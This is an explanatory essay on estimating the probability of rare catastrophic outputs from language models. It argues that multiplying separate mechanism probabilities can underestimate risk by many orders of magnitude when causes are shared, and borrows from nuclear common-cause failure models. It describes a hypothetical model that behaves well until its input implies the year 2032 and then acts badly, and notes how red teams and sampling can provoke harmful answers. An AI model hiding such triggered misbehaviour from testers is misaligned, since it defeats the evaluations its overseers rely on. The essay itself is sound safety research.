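# When Multiplying the Probabilities of Separate Mechanisms Underestimates Catastrophic Model Behaviour

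## Why probabilities of catastrophic outputs are built from parts

Low probability estimation means estimating how often an AI model produces a kind of output that is too rare to appear in any practical amount of testing. People study it because of harmful outputs. A language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot, which produces text one fragment at a time) may behave well on every input its developers try and still respond to some unusual input in a way that would be unacceptable even once. One family of proposed methods estimates the probability of such a response indirectly. Researchers look for the parts of the model's internal computation that must be active for the response to occur, measure how often each part is active, and combine these frequencies, usually by multiplying them. Multiplication is correct only if the parts are active independently of one another. If they tend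 to be active together, the product can be too small by many orders of magnitude, and in safety work an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

### What the probability refers to

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the problem formally. They start from a model M, an input distribution D (a specified population of inputs, with a probability for each) and a yes-or-no property C of the model's outputs. The target is

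Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

or in words, the chance that an input drawn from D leads the model to an output with the property.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published in 2024 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth would qualify, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable rather than catastrophic. Calculating the probability of a catastrophe requires turning this definition into a test that a computer can run on an output, which ARC calls a catastrophe detector. ARC says it does not know how to build a good one and treats that as a separate problem.

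A model's probability of catastrophe depends on the distribution of its inputs. Requests for help with a weapon are rare among all messages but common among messages from people trying to get past a model's safeguards. Wu and Hilton say they care about tiny probabilities because rare behaviour can become much more likely when the input distribution shifts, especially when an adversary chooses the new inputs. ARC extends the idea to red teams, the testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. A red team produces inputs, so it also defines a distribution, and its chance of success on each attempt may be small but not zero.

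A mechanism here is any part of a model's internal computation that contributes to a given output. In the recorded talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton imagines a model that behaves normally until its input implies that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could feed it newspaper articles with altered dates, but the forged details would probably be inconsistent, and a capable model could detect that. Suppose instead that researchers look inside the model and find three neurons (units that each hold a single number). One responds to the president's name and the others to other details of the articles, and the bad output follows whenever all three fire together. Even if the researchers don't know what text would make all three fire, they can tell from the wiring that the bad output is possible, and they can measure how often each neuron fires.

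### Where sampling runs out

A simple way to estimate the probability of a bad output is to draw N inputs, run the model on each, and count the bad outputs. If the true probability is p, the chance of counting none is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np) when p is small. That chance is 37% when p is 1/N and 99% when p is a hundred times smaller. With a million samples, a tester will therefore almost always count zero bad outputs, whether p is 10^-8, 10^-10 or 10^-20. Wu and Hilton use the last two values to make this point. A run with no bad outputs makes any p much above 3/N implausible, but it can't distinguish between the values below that.

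This matters more because models receive far more inputs in use than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for deployed models. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, and it had about 700 million weekly users. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* puts weekly users at more than one billion, so the number of messages has probably risen too.

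*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that receives a million queries a day. If each query has a 10^-6 probability of producing a harmful output, the service produces one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, because some days have several.) At 2.5 billion messages a day, a probability of one in a billion still means two or three harmful outputs daily, yet a test of a million samples would have a 99.9% chance of finding none.

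Catastrophic outputs can be rare partly because chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same input may produce a harmful answer only occasionally. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always picking its most probable next word, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These responses are not catastrophes in ARC's sense, but they show how much testing one answer per input can miss. The formal definition already covers this randomness, because one can treat the random choices as part of the input.

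Deployment also lasts longer than training. ARC points out that a model could act catastrophically with a constant probability low enough that no incident occurs during training, but high enough that one is likely eventually during deployment.

Better sampling methods help up to a point. In importance sampling, researchers draw from a skewed distribution in which the bad output is more common, then reweight the results to correct for the skew. Angell and colleagues use this method to estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 from only 500 samples. But the sample has to include some bad outputs before they can be reweighted. Hilton gives cryptographic hash functions as an example where this fails. A computer can evaluate such a function quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find an input that gives a long string of zeros. If a model's bad behaviour depended on such an input, the search would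 find nothing and the estimate would be zero. This is why researchers are interested in estimates that don't require finding a triggering input.

### Multiplying and adding

If researchers have identified the relevant mechanisms and measured how often each is active, the way they combine those frequencies depends on how the mechanisms lead to harm.

When harm requires several conditions at once, their probabilities are multiplied. Two independent conditions that each hold on 1 input in 1,000 hold together on 1 in a million. If any one of several routes is enough to cause harm, the probabilities of the routes are added, so three routes with a probability of 10^-9 each give about 3 × 10^-9. For independent routes, the exact probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃), which is almost the same as the sum when the probabilities are small. Jones and colleagues use this form for the chance of at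 least one failure across many queries. A real model may require both operations because it may have several routes to harm, each with several conditions.

Multiplying probabilities can produce a much larger error than adding them. If the same inputs set off more than one route, the sum counts those inputs more than once and comes out too high, but by at most a factor equal to the number of routes. The error in a product of marginal probabilities (the probabilities of the separate events, each taken alone) has no such limit.

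It also offers much larger savings, as two examples from ARC show. In the 2024 one, the catastrophe detector converts each action that the model suggests into a point in a many-dimensional space, and flags the action if the point lies too far out in twenty specific directions simultaneously. For each direction, researchers try to find a feature in the model, meaning a pattern of activation that corresponds to something recognisable, which pushes the point out that way. If each feature is active on 1 input in 100, the estimate for all twenty is

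(1/100)^20 = 10^-40.

No practical amount of sampling could measure a probability that small directly, but ten thousand inputs are enough to measure each feature's rate fairly well. Small errors in the rates matter little. If all twenty measurements were 10% too low, the product would be about eight times too low, which is less than one order of magnitude out of forty.

The example in Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has fewer, rarer parts. Its detector reports a catastrophe exactly when the model's output satisfies all three predicates (true-or-false tests). Each holds for one input in a million, so the product of their probabilities is 10^-18. Observing all three together would take around 10^18 samples, while estimating them separately would take around a million each, or 3 million in all. Both counts are rough, since a million samples will miss a one-in-a-million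 event 37% of the time, but the second is about 300 billion times smaller.

ARC presents these calculations as simplified illustrations. It calls the 2025 example "simplistic" and expects that practical cases will require understanding far more sophisticated structure than three independent tests. That example assumes researchers already understand the model and the input distribution well enough to know that the three events are independent, apart from small variation that the structure does not predict. The 2024 example multiplies the probabilities without first stating such an assumption, though elsewhere in the same document ARC names the one behind such estimates, the presumption of independence. Roughly, this means treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Both calculations therefore show what a researcher would gain if the mechanisms were independent,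 but neither is evidence that the mechanisms of any actual model are.

### Independence and shared causes

Two events A and B are statistically independent when

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

The left side is the joint probability, the chance that both A and B occur on the same occasion, and the right side is the product of their individual (marginal) probabilities. The equality means that learning A has occurred does not change the probability of B.

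Suppose two colleagues commute on the same railway line. On 95% of working days the line runs normally, and each has a 2% chance of being late, for reasons of their own. On the other 5% the line breaks down, and each has an 80% chance of being late. Each is therefore late on 5.9% of days. Multiplying 5.9% by itself gives a 0.35% chance that both are late on the same day, or about one day in 290. The true figure is 3.2%, or about one day in 31, and nearly all of it comes from the breakdowns.

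The breakdown is a common cause, a single condition that brings about several events at once. Neither colleague makes the other late, and a study of how each travels to the station would find no link between them. Their latenesses are also conditionally independent, which means independent once some further fact is fixed. Here, that fact is whether the day is a normal day or a breakdown day. The latenesses are independent within each kind of day and become dependent only when the two kinds are mixed, so a claim of independence always has to include the population over which it holds.

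The error grows quickly with more people. For ten colleagues on the same line, multiplying the marginals gives a probability of about 5 × 10^-13 that all ten are late on a given working day. They are actually all late on about one working day in 190, or more than once a year. The product is too low by a factor of ten billion, even though every marginal is exactly right.

ARC is aware of this problem and gives small examples of it. In one, a circuit takes three fair coin flips and outputs 1 if flips one and two are both heads and flips two and three are both heads. Each pair is both heads with probability 1/4, so multiplying gives 1/16. But the second flip is in both pairs, so the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three flips are heads, which has probability 1/8. Another example is a logical formula made of many clauses, each of which holds if at least one of three true-or-false conditions is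 met. If most of the conditions require a variable to be true, an assignment with many true variables tends to satisfy many clauses at once, so multiplying the clauses' separate probabilities underestimates how often the whole formula holds. ARC corrects for this by fixing the number of true variables, multiplying within each case, and averaging over the cases. The same procedure gives the right answer in the commuter example.

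An absence of correlation does not settle the matter. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that whitening, a standard transformation that removes correlation from a set of measurements, guarantees independence only under stronger assumptions about their distribution. Their own method also involves a product, but a product of conditional probabilities, and that kind is safe. For any three events whatever,

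P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Any mistake comes from replacing the second and third factors with P(B) and P(C) because these are easier to measure.

In ARC's example with three predicates, once the marginal probabilities are fixed, those two factors determine the joint probability. If both equal one in a million, as independence requires, the joint probability is 10^-18, and a catastrophe would occur about once in a million years on a service handling 2.5 billion messages a day. If some common cause raises both to one in a thousand, the joint probability becomes 10^-12, and a catastrophe would occur about once every 400 days. A researcher would get no warning of this from the 3 million samples used to estimate the marginals, because they would almost certainly not contain a single input on which even two of the predicates held. If one condition sets off all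 three predicates every time, the joint probability is 10^-6, and a catastrophe would occur 2,500 times a day. The marginals are identical in all three cases, so a researcher would need other information to find out how far the product can be from the true joint probability when independence is false.

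## What separate probabilities can and cannot determine

Marginal probabilities confine a joint probability to a range, and mathematicians have long known the exact ends of that range. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, trace the limits to George Boole in 1854 and to Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that nobody can tighten them without some information about dependence. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the Fréchet bounds are

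max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − n + 1) ≤ P(all occur) ≤ the smallest p

the largest p ≤ P(any occurs) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

Several events can't occur together more often than the rarest of them occurs, and the probability that at least one occurs is no lower than that of the most likely event. The sum in the second line counts any overlap more than once, so it may be too high but never too low. *An Introduction to Copulas* (Haugh, 2016) sets out the argument for the lower limit in the first line. Each event fails to occur with probability 1 − p, so the probability that at least one fails to occur is at most the sum of these, and the probability that all of them occur is at least 1 minus that sum.

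The bounds narrow down how often common events all occur together, but they are much less informative for rare events. If three events each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three occur is between 0.7 and 0.9, so the product, 0.729, can't be far off. Ferson and colleagues also work through three events with probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The probability that at least one occurs is between 0.003 and 0.006, a factor of two, but the probability that all three occur could be anywhere between 0 and 0.001.

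If three mechanisms are each active on 1 input in 1,000, and a harmful output follows whenever all three are active, the product of their probabilities is 10^-9. The probability that all three are active together could be as high as 10^-3, a million times the product. On a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, the product implies two or three harmful outputs daily, while the separate probabilities are consistent with any number from zero to 2.5 million. The gap between the product and the maximum widens with the number of mechanisms. For the Alignment Research Center's twenty features, each active on 1 input in 100, the product is 10^-40 and the maximum is 10^-2.

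*Extremal Dependence Concepts* (Puccetti and Wang, 2015) points out that infinitely many joint distributions typically share the same marginals, so measuring the marginals more precisely doesn't determine the joint distribution.

People disagree about what to do when they know only the marginal probabilities. Ferson and colleagues object to assuming independence just because there is no evidence about dependence, and recommend computing bounds instead. The Alignment Research Center's presumption of independence is close to what they object to, but it is only a starting estimate. An analyst can reasonably start from independence when making a best guess, but not when giving a safety guarantee. The bounds alone also make a poor guarantee, since a range from zero to one in a thousand would rule out almost any model. Even rough knowledge of the dependence narrows the range. If an analyst can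 argue that two events are at least as likely to occur together as independent events would be, the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on the joint probability. If they can be at most that likely to occur together, the product is an upper bound.

### A hidden condition

Suppose that some condition the researchers haven't identified holds on 1 input in 10,000. When it holds, each mechanism is active with probability 0.9, independently of the other two. To keep each marginal at 10^-3, each mechanism must be active on the remaining inputs with probability

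(0.001 − 0.0001 × 0.9) / 0.9999 ≈ 0.00091.

The probability that all three are active is then

0.0001 × 0.9³ + 0.9999 × 0.00091³ ≈ 7.3 × 10^-5,

about 73,000 times the product. The second term contributes less than a billionth. On 2.5 billion messages a day, this means about 182,000 harmful outputs instead of two or three.

Jacob Hilton's imaginary model, which misbehaves when its input implies that the year is 2032, could rely on three neurons that respond to different details. Each neuron occasionally fires on ordinary text, for different reasons, but a convincing article from 2032 contains all the details and makes all three fire.

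The condition accounts for only 9% of each mechanism's activations (0.9 × 0.0001 out of 0.001), so a researcher who looked through examples of one mechanism activating would mostly see unrelated inputs and could easily overlook the condition. Yet it accounts for almost every case in which all three mechanisms activate together, and the joint probability is close to the probability of the condition. Reliability engineers use the term beta factor for the share of a component's failures that corresponds to the 9% here.

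Requiring more mechanisms lowers the true probability of harm far less than it lowers the product. If harm required ten such mechanisms instead of three, the product would fall from 10^-9 to 10^-30, but the true probability would fall only by about half, to 3.5 × 10^-5, because each extra mechanism is nearly always active when the condition holds. The condition can also be a matter of degree. Some inputs may be more likely than others to activate each mechanism, much as some inputs are harder than others for every program that processes them.

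The mechanisms in a model can be independent even though they all respond to the same input. Puccetti and Wang give the example of a random number between 0 and 1, written out in decimals. The digits in the odd places form one number and those in the even places form another, and these two numbers are independent. Dependence arises when mechanisms respond to the same or related aspects of the input, and their separate probabilities don't show whether they do.

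### Small correlations between rare events

The correlation between any two of the mechanisms in this example is only 0.08, which most people would call negligible. To compute a correlation between events, statisticians score each event as 1 when it occurs and 0 when it doesn't. If the events have probabilities a and b and their correlation is r, then

P(A and B) = ab + r √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b)).

When both have the same probability p, dividing by p gives

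P(B given A) = p + r(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and r = 0.081, the second mechanism is active on 8.2% of the inputs that activate the first, compared with 0.1% of inputs in general. The two are therefore active together 82 times as often as independence would predict. For rare events, the effect of a correlation depends on its size relative to p, so even a correlation of 0.001 would double how often the two mechanisms are active together.

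Ferson and colleagues include in their list of risk assessment "myths" the belief that analysts can safely ignore small correlations. They trace it to a 1992 paper about estimating averages, where small correlations often have little effect, and note that risk analysts usually care more about extremes.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, studied GPT-2 large, an older language model, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features chosen from a large set. On average, 64 of the 20,480 features were active on each token (a fragment of text), so the average feature was active on about 1 token in 320. Across some 209 million pairs of features, the correlation averaged 0.0023 in absolute value. Two features of average frequency with a positive correlation of that size would be active together 1.7 times as often as if they were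 independent.

With that average, up to 2.8% of the pairs, or nearly six million, could still have much larger correlations of 0.08 or more, though the real number may be far lower. The mechanisms behind a particular harmful output are also not randomly selected from the 20,480, since they all contribute to the same behaviour. Levinson aimed to make each feature represent a single, separate concept, but the best version of the training method reduced the average correlation by only 7.5%, so most of the dependence remained.

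### Why checking every pair is not enough

The marginals and the correlation determine the joint probability of two events. For three or more events, the marginals and pairwise correlations are not enough, and Haugh lists the belief that they are as a common fallacy. If each pair of mechanisms in the running example is active together on 8.2 inputs in 100,000, all three could be active together on nearly all of those inputs, as happens under the hidden condition, or on none of them, if each pair coincided on different inputs.

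The product of separate probabilities can be far off even when every pair of events is independent. When two fair coins are tossed, any two of these three events are independent: the first coin shows heads, the second shows heads, and the coins match. But two heads always match, so all three events occur together with probability 1/4, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/8.

The error is larger when the events are rare. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) studies what pairwise independence guarantees. It quotes an earlier bound that limits the probability of all three mechanisms being active in the running example to 10^-6, a thousand times the product. All three can't be active more often than any two are, and two independent mechanisms are active together with probability 10^-6. The probability can reach this limit because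 the third mechanism can be active whenever the other two are without changing any of the pairwise probabilities.

For the Alignment Research Center's twenty features, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 10^-4, which is also attainable. A researcher could therefore test all 190 pairs, correctly find that each pair is independent, and still report a probability 36 orders of magnitude too low.

Testing each mechanism for independence from just one other isn't enough either. Ferson and colleagues show that if X is independent of Y and Y is independent of Z, it doesn't follow that X and Z are independent. If the first and third mechanisms in the running example were always active together and the second were independent of both, the joint probability would be 10^-6 instead of 10^-9.

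Measuring the joint probabilities of pairs of mechanisms is still useful, because the joint probability of all the mechanisms cannot exceed the smallest pairwise value. In the hidden-condition example, this lowers the upper bound from 10^-3 to 8.2 × 10^-5, only slightly above the true value of 7.3 × 10^-5.

### When the product is too high

Dependence can also make the product an overestimate. If one mechanism is active only on English text and another only on French, they may never be active on the same input, even though the product of their marginal probabilities is positive. Ferson and colleagues give an engineering example with two redundant safety systems, one of which always responds first to a particular kind of stimulus. That system wears down while the other stays in good condition, so the two may fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

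When events are rare, their correlation coefficient can be close to zero even if they never occur together. For two events that each have a probability of 0.001, the correlation in that case is about −0.001, which is the lowest possible value. The highest is 1.

In the running example, the product can exceed the true probability by at most 10^-9, since a probability can't be below zero, but it can fall short by almost 10^-3. An auditor who multiplies marginals may therefore slightly overstate the risk if the mechanisms exclude one another, but greatly understate it if they share a cause.

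### Multiplying conditional probabilities

The product of conditional probabilities from the previous section, known as the chain rule, avoids the problem because it holds under any kind of dependence. In the hidden-condition example,

0.001 × 0.0818 × 0.891 ≈ 7.3 × 10^-5.

The factors rise steeply. The first mechanism is active on 1 input in 1,000, the second on about 1 in 12 of those, and the third on almost nine-tenths of the inputs that activate both. Each additional active mechanism makes it more likely that the hidden condition holds. The researcher doesn't need to identify the condition, because the conditional probabilities already include its effect.

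Those probabilities are harder to measure because only about 1 input in 12,000 activates the first two mechanisms together. A researcher who drew inputs at random would need 1.2 million of them to get a hundred on which to measure the last factor. The chain rule saves samples only if the researcher can generate inputs, or activations, that already satisfy the earlier conditions.

Parulekar and Liu estimate the probability of a rare output in steps, using a score that rises as an activation approaches that output. They set a series of increasing thresholds for the score. At each one, they discard the activations below it, copy those above it, and vary the copies before moving on to the next. The estimate is the product of the fractions that passed each threshold. Thirty steps that each let through half of the activations would give about 10^-9, although no single step involves a rare event.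 The formula is exact, but Parulekar and Liu vary the copies according to a fitted model of typical activations, so any mismatch between that model and the real distribution carries over into the estimate.

### How many inputs it takes to see a coincidence

A researcher who tests the running example on 10,000 random inputs will see each mechanism active about ten times, enough to estimate its frequency to within about a third. The sample reveals much less about coincidences. Under the hidden condition, the expected number of inputs that activate all three mechanisms is 0.73, and the chance of seeing none is

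(1 − 0.0000729)^10,000 ≈ 0.48.

About half of such tests would therefore show no sign of the harmful combination. If the mechanisms were independent, almost every test would show none, so finding none does little to establish whether they are independent.

Drug-safety specialists also use the 3/N limit from the previous section when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. They call it the "rule of 3", and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the risk. For 10,000 inputs, the limit is 3 × 10^-4, which is 300,000 times the product of the separate probabilities. The rule also applies to subgroups, but a sample of 10,000 contains, on average, only one input on which the hidden condition holds. For a subgroup of one, the limit is 3, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

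In the hidden-condition example, a researcher would need about 41,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a triple coincidence. Estimating its frequency to within about 10% would take around a hundred coincidences, which means 1.4 million inputs. Showing by sampling that the true probability was as low as the product would take 3 billion inputs with no coincidences.

Looking for inputs that activate any two of the mechanisms gives an earlier warning. A sample of 10,000 has only a 3% chance of containing such an input if the mechanisms are independent, but a 63% chance with the hidden condition. One such input would be good reason to doubt independence, though it wouldn't show how large the joint probability is. Larger samples make this check much stronger. Levinson used 35 million tokens to measure how often features coincided. Among 35 million random inputs, two independent mechanisms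 with the frequencies in the running example would coincide about 35 times, and all three would almost certainly never coincide.

### When the hidden condition becomes more common

These figures hold only if the hidden condition continues to occur in 1 input in 10,000. Adversaries can make rare failures more common in deployment, but Parulekar and Liu note that a model may also pursue an unintended goal in circumstances that its training didn't cover. In Hilton's example, the passage of time alone would make the failure more common, because texts that imply the year is 2032 are rare now but will be ordinary in 2032.

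The table keeps the mechanisms exactly as they were and changes only how common the condition is.

| Inputs with the hidden condition | Each mechanism active | All three active | True probability divided by product of current marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 × 10^-4 | 7.5 × 10^-10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^-3 | 7.3 × 10^-5 | 73,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 × 10^-3 | 7.3 × 10^-4 | 120,000 |
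| 1 in 100 | 9.9 × 10^-3 | 7.3 × 10^-3 | 7,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 9.1 × 10^-2 | 7.3 × 10^-2 | 97 |

When the condition goes from 1 input in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, harmful outputs also become ten times as common, but each mechanism's own frequency does not double. An operator who monitored the mechanisms separately would therefore see only a modest change. Multiplying the new frequencies would give 6 × 10^-9, six times the previous estimate but still far below the true frequency of harmful outputs.

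Towards the bottom of the table, the product gets closer to the true probability because the mechanisms are no longer rare. But if someone still relies on the original estimate of 10^-9 when the condition reaches 1 input in 100, that estimate is too low by a factor of 7.3 million.

The top row also matters because a test distribution may exclude the condition altogether. A careful researcher would then correctly report that the mechanisms are independent in the test, but that finding would be badly wrong for the deployed model.

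### Adding the probabilities of routes

Sums are safer when any one of several routes is enough to cause harm. If the list of routes is complete and each probability is right, the sum is an upper bound on the probability of harm, however the routes depend on each other. The bound is also fairly tight when every pair of events is independent. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that in this case the sum (capped at 1) is at most a third larger than the highest possible probability that at least one event occurs.

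A sum can therefore be too low only if the list is missing a route or has wrong figures. Angell and colleagues found that some queries drew a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. A list compiled from a few hundred answers to each query would probably leave out the routes that led to those harmful answers.

Other routes to harm exist only when mechanisms interact. Suppose a researcher activates each mechanism alone, sees no harm, and assigns each a probability of zero. If two of them cause harm in combination, the sum of zero underestimates the true probability. Listing the combinations would fix this, but 20,480 features form about 210 million pairs and over a trillion triples.

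The estimate for a single route may also be too low, particularly if it is itself a product. For example, three routes might each have an estimated probability of 10^-9, with one of them requiring the three mechanisms of the running example. Correctly adding the estimates gives 3 × 10^-9, but with the hidden condition, that route alone has a probability of 7.3 × 10^-5.

### Adding contributions to a total

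This safety doesn't extend to sums of the mechanisms' contributions. Many mechanisms add varying amounts to a total instead of switching on or off, and the harmful output appears when the total crosses a threshold. The probability of that output is then a tail probability of the total, which dependence between the mechanisms can change enormously.

Suppose twenty contributions each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If they are independent, their total has a variance of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.47, and it exceeds a threshold of five standard deviations, or 22.4, with probability 2.9 × 10^-7.

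Now give every pair a correlation of 0.05, keeping the contributions jointly Gaussian. The variance of n such contributions with correlation ρ is

n + n(n − 1)ρ = 20 + 20 × 19 × 0.05 = 39.

The standard deviation rises to 6.24, so the same threshold is now 3.58 standard deviations from the mean, and the probability of crossing it is 1.7 × 10^-4, about 600 times higher. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to see in a plot of any one pair, but there are 190 pairs and their effects add up. With a hundred contributions and a threshold again five standard deviations from the mean, the same correlation would raise the probability about 70,000-fold.

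Negative correlations can remove the tail altogether. Puccetti and Wang describe Gaussian variables that cancel exactly, so their total never changes. For twenty contributions of equal variance, this happens when every pair has a correlation of −1/19, or about −0.053. Raising the correlation from −0.053 to 0.05 therefore increases the chance of crossing the threshold from zero to 1.7 × 10^-4, without changing any single contribution's distribution.

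Zero correlation is reassuring only if the contributions are jointly Gaussian, which is a stronger condition than each being Gaussian. Suppose there are two contributions, and a coin toss decides whether the second equals the first or its negative. Both are Gaussian and their correlation is zero. But half the time the total is twice the first contribution, so the total crosses a threshold of five standard deviations about 350 times as often as it would if the two were independent.

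Ferson and colleagues reach a similar result without Gaussian variables. They add two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25. If the two are independent, both take their maximum value 1 time in 625. If we know only that their correlation is zero, this could happen as often as 1 time in 25, which is also the upper limit when we know nothing about their dependence. Statisticians use a separate measure, tail dependence, for how strongly extreme values tend to occur together.

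## Common-cause failure models and the record of nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have had to estimate joint probabilities of rare events since the 1970s. When a reactor loses outside power, emergency diesel generators run the pumps that keep it cool, and plants have more than one generator in case the first fails. If each of three generators fails to start 1 time in 1,000, multiplying the probabilities gives a 1 in a billion chance that all three fail, the same as for the three mechanisms in the running example.

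The backup generators at a nuclear plant often come from the same manufacturer, burn the same fuel and depend on the same maintenance crew. A contaminated fuel delivery or a mistake in the maintenance instructions can disable all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### A floor under redundancy

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to some cables. The fire spread and disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Later that year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, the first thorough attempt to calculate the probability of a major reactor accident. When its analysts suspected that failures were linked but couldn't tell how strongly, they treated the product of the probabilities as a lower limit and the smallest single probability as an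 upper limit. They then took the geometric mean of the two. In the running example, this would give

√(10^-9 × 10^-3) = 10^-6.

This is a thousand times the product, but no evidence about dependence went into it.

In *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, Apostolakis (1975) studied how common-mode failures affect the reliability of redundant systems. That same year Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed the beta-factor model, which replaces the geometric mean with a quantity that analysts can estimate from experience.

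Let Q be the probability that a component fails when needed. Fleming divided it into two parts. A fraction β of the component's failures have a cause that it shares with its redundant partners, so the probability of such a failure is βQ. The remaining (1 − β)Q covers causes that affect only that component. Fleming also assumed that a shared cause disables every partner. All n components therefore fail either when the shared cause occurs or when each of them happens to fail separately:

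P(all n fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)^n + βQ.

(The formula is approximate because it ignores the very small chance that both happen at once.)

The second term, βQ, doesn't depend on n, so adding components can't bring the probability that they all fail together below βQ. With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, that probability is 5.09 × 10^-5 for two components and 5.00 × 10^-5 for three. The third component lowers the risk by less than 2%, whereas under independence it would lower it by a factor of 1,000. Engineers can reduce βQ by making each component more reliable, or by making shared causes rarer, for instance by buying the second generator from a different manufacturer.

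With the same β of 0.05, the three mechanisms in the running example are all active on about 5 inputs in 100,000, whereas multiplying their probabilities gives 1 in a billion. For the Alignment Research Center's twenty features, each active on 1 input in 100, even a β of 0.01 gives a probability of 10^-4 that all are active together, whereas multiplying gives 10^-40. These values of β are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any model.

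Under this formula, multiplying is safe only if β is far below Q^(n−1), the value at which the shared term equals the whole product. That value is one in a million for the three mechanisms and 10^-38 for the twenty features. Anyone who multiplies the three probabilities therefore assumes that far fewer than one activation in a million has a cause that also activates the other two mechanisms.

### Causes that reach only part of the group

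Fleming's assumption that a shared cause disables every partner is natural for a pair of components, but it can be much too pessimistic for a large group. A faulty batch of parts may have gone into only two generators out of four. In 1983 Fleming and a colleague, A. M. Kalinowski, extended the method to deal with such cases. In their multiple Greek letter model, β is the probability that the cause of a component's failure also disables at least one partner. If it does, γ is the probability that it disables at least one more, and δ, ε and so on extend the series. For a group of three, the probability that a single cause disables all of them is

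βγQ.

If β is 0.05 and γ is 0.5, the floor for three components drops from 5 × 10^-5 to 2.5 × 10^-5. If γ and all the later letters equal 1, the model reduces to the original one.

The alpha-factor model, which Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed in 1987, contains similar information in a form that is easier to estimate. For a group of m components, α₂ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly two fail, α₃ the fraction in which exactly three fail, and so on. If n_k is the number of events in which k components failed, then

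α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m).

An analyst can work this out by counting events, without knowing how many times the equipment started successfully.

These fractions are easy to confuse with β. Suppose a plant always tests two generators at the same time and records 98 events in which one failed and 2 in which both did, so α₂ is 2%. Those 100 events include 102 individual failures, 4 of them in the double failures, so β is 3.9%. If the plant instead tests one generator at a time and checks the other only after a failure, each event starts from a particular generator and the two fractions are the same. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) gives a separate formula for each kind of testing, and their results differ by almost a factor of two for the same α₂. The same confusion could arise with a language model, depending on whether researchers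 start from the inputs that activate one chosen mechanism or from those that activate any mechanism in the group.

Shock models describe the shared cause itself. In the binomial failure rate model, which William Vesely introduced in 1977, a shock hits the whole group with probability μ, and each component then fails with probability p, independently of the others. A shock therefore disables all n components with probability

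μpⁿ.

The hidden condition in the running example is a shock of this kind, with μ = 10^-4 and p = 0.9. If p were 0.5, the shock would account for 5% of each mechanism's activations. The beta-factor model would then give a floor of 5 × 10^-5 for any number of mechanisms, while the shock model would give 1.25 × 10^-5 for three mechanisms, about 10^-7 for ten and about 10^-10 for twenty.

Adding components does not lower the probability of failure from a cause that disables all of them. Redundancy still helps against causes that miss some components, though much less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. If twenty independent mechanisms each failed on 1 input in 1,000, the probability of all of them failing on the same input would be 10^-60.

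### From event reports to ratios

In *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021) trace the official US approach to common-cause failures through three publications by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The first, in 1988, set out a framework for including these failures in risk studies. In 1998 the NRC published guidelines for modelling them and analysing the data, and in 2007 it revised its instructions for collecting and classifying events. NRC risk models of US reactors now use alpha factors.

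Idaho National Laboratory estimates the factors from a database of plants' failure reports. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) counts an event as a common-cause failure only if at least two components in the same system fail or deteriorate close together in time, from a single shared cause. Failures that result from a breakdown in other equipment don't count, because analysts include those links in the risk model explicitly. The factors therefore cover the dependence that remains after analysts have modelled the connections they know about.

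Few events are clear-cut, so analysts spread each one over several possibilities. If one of three pumps fails and the other two have deteriorated so much that each has a 10% chance of failing, the event counts as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple. (The 0.01 is itself a product, 0.1 × 0.1, which treats the two deteriorated pumps as independent once the shared cause has occurred.)

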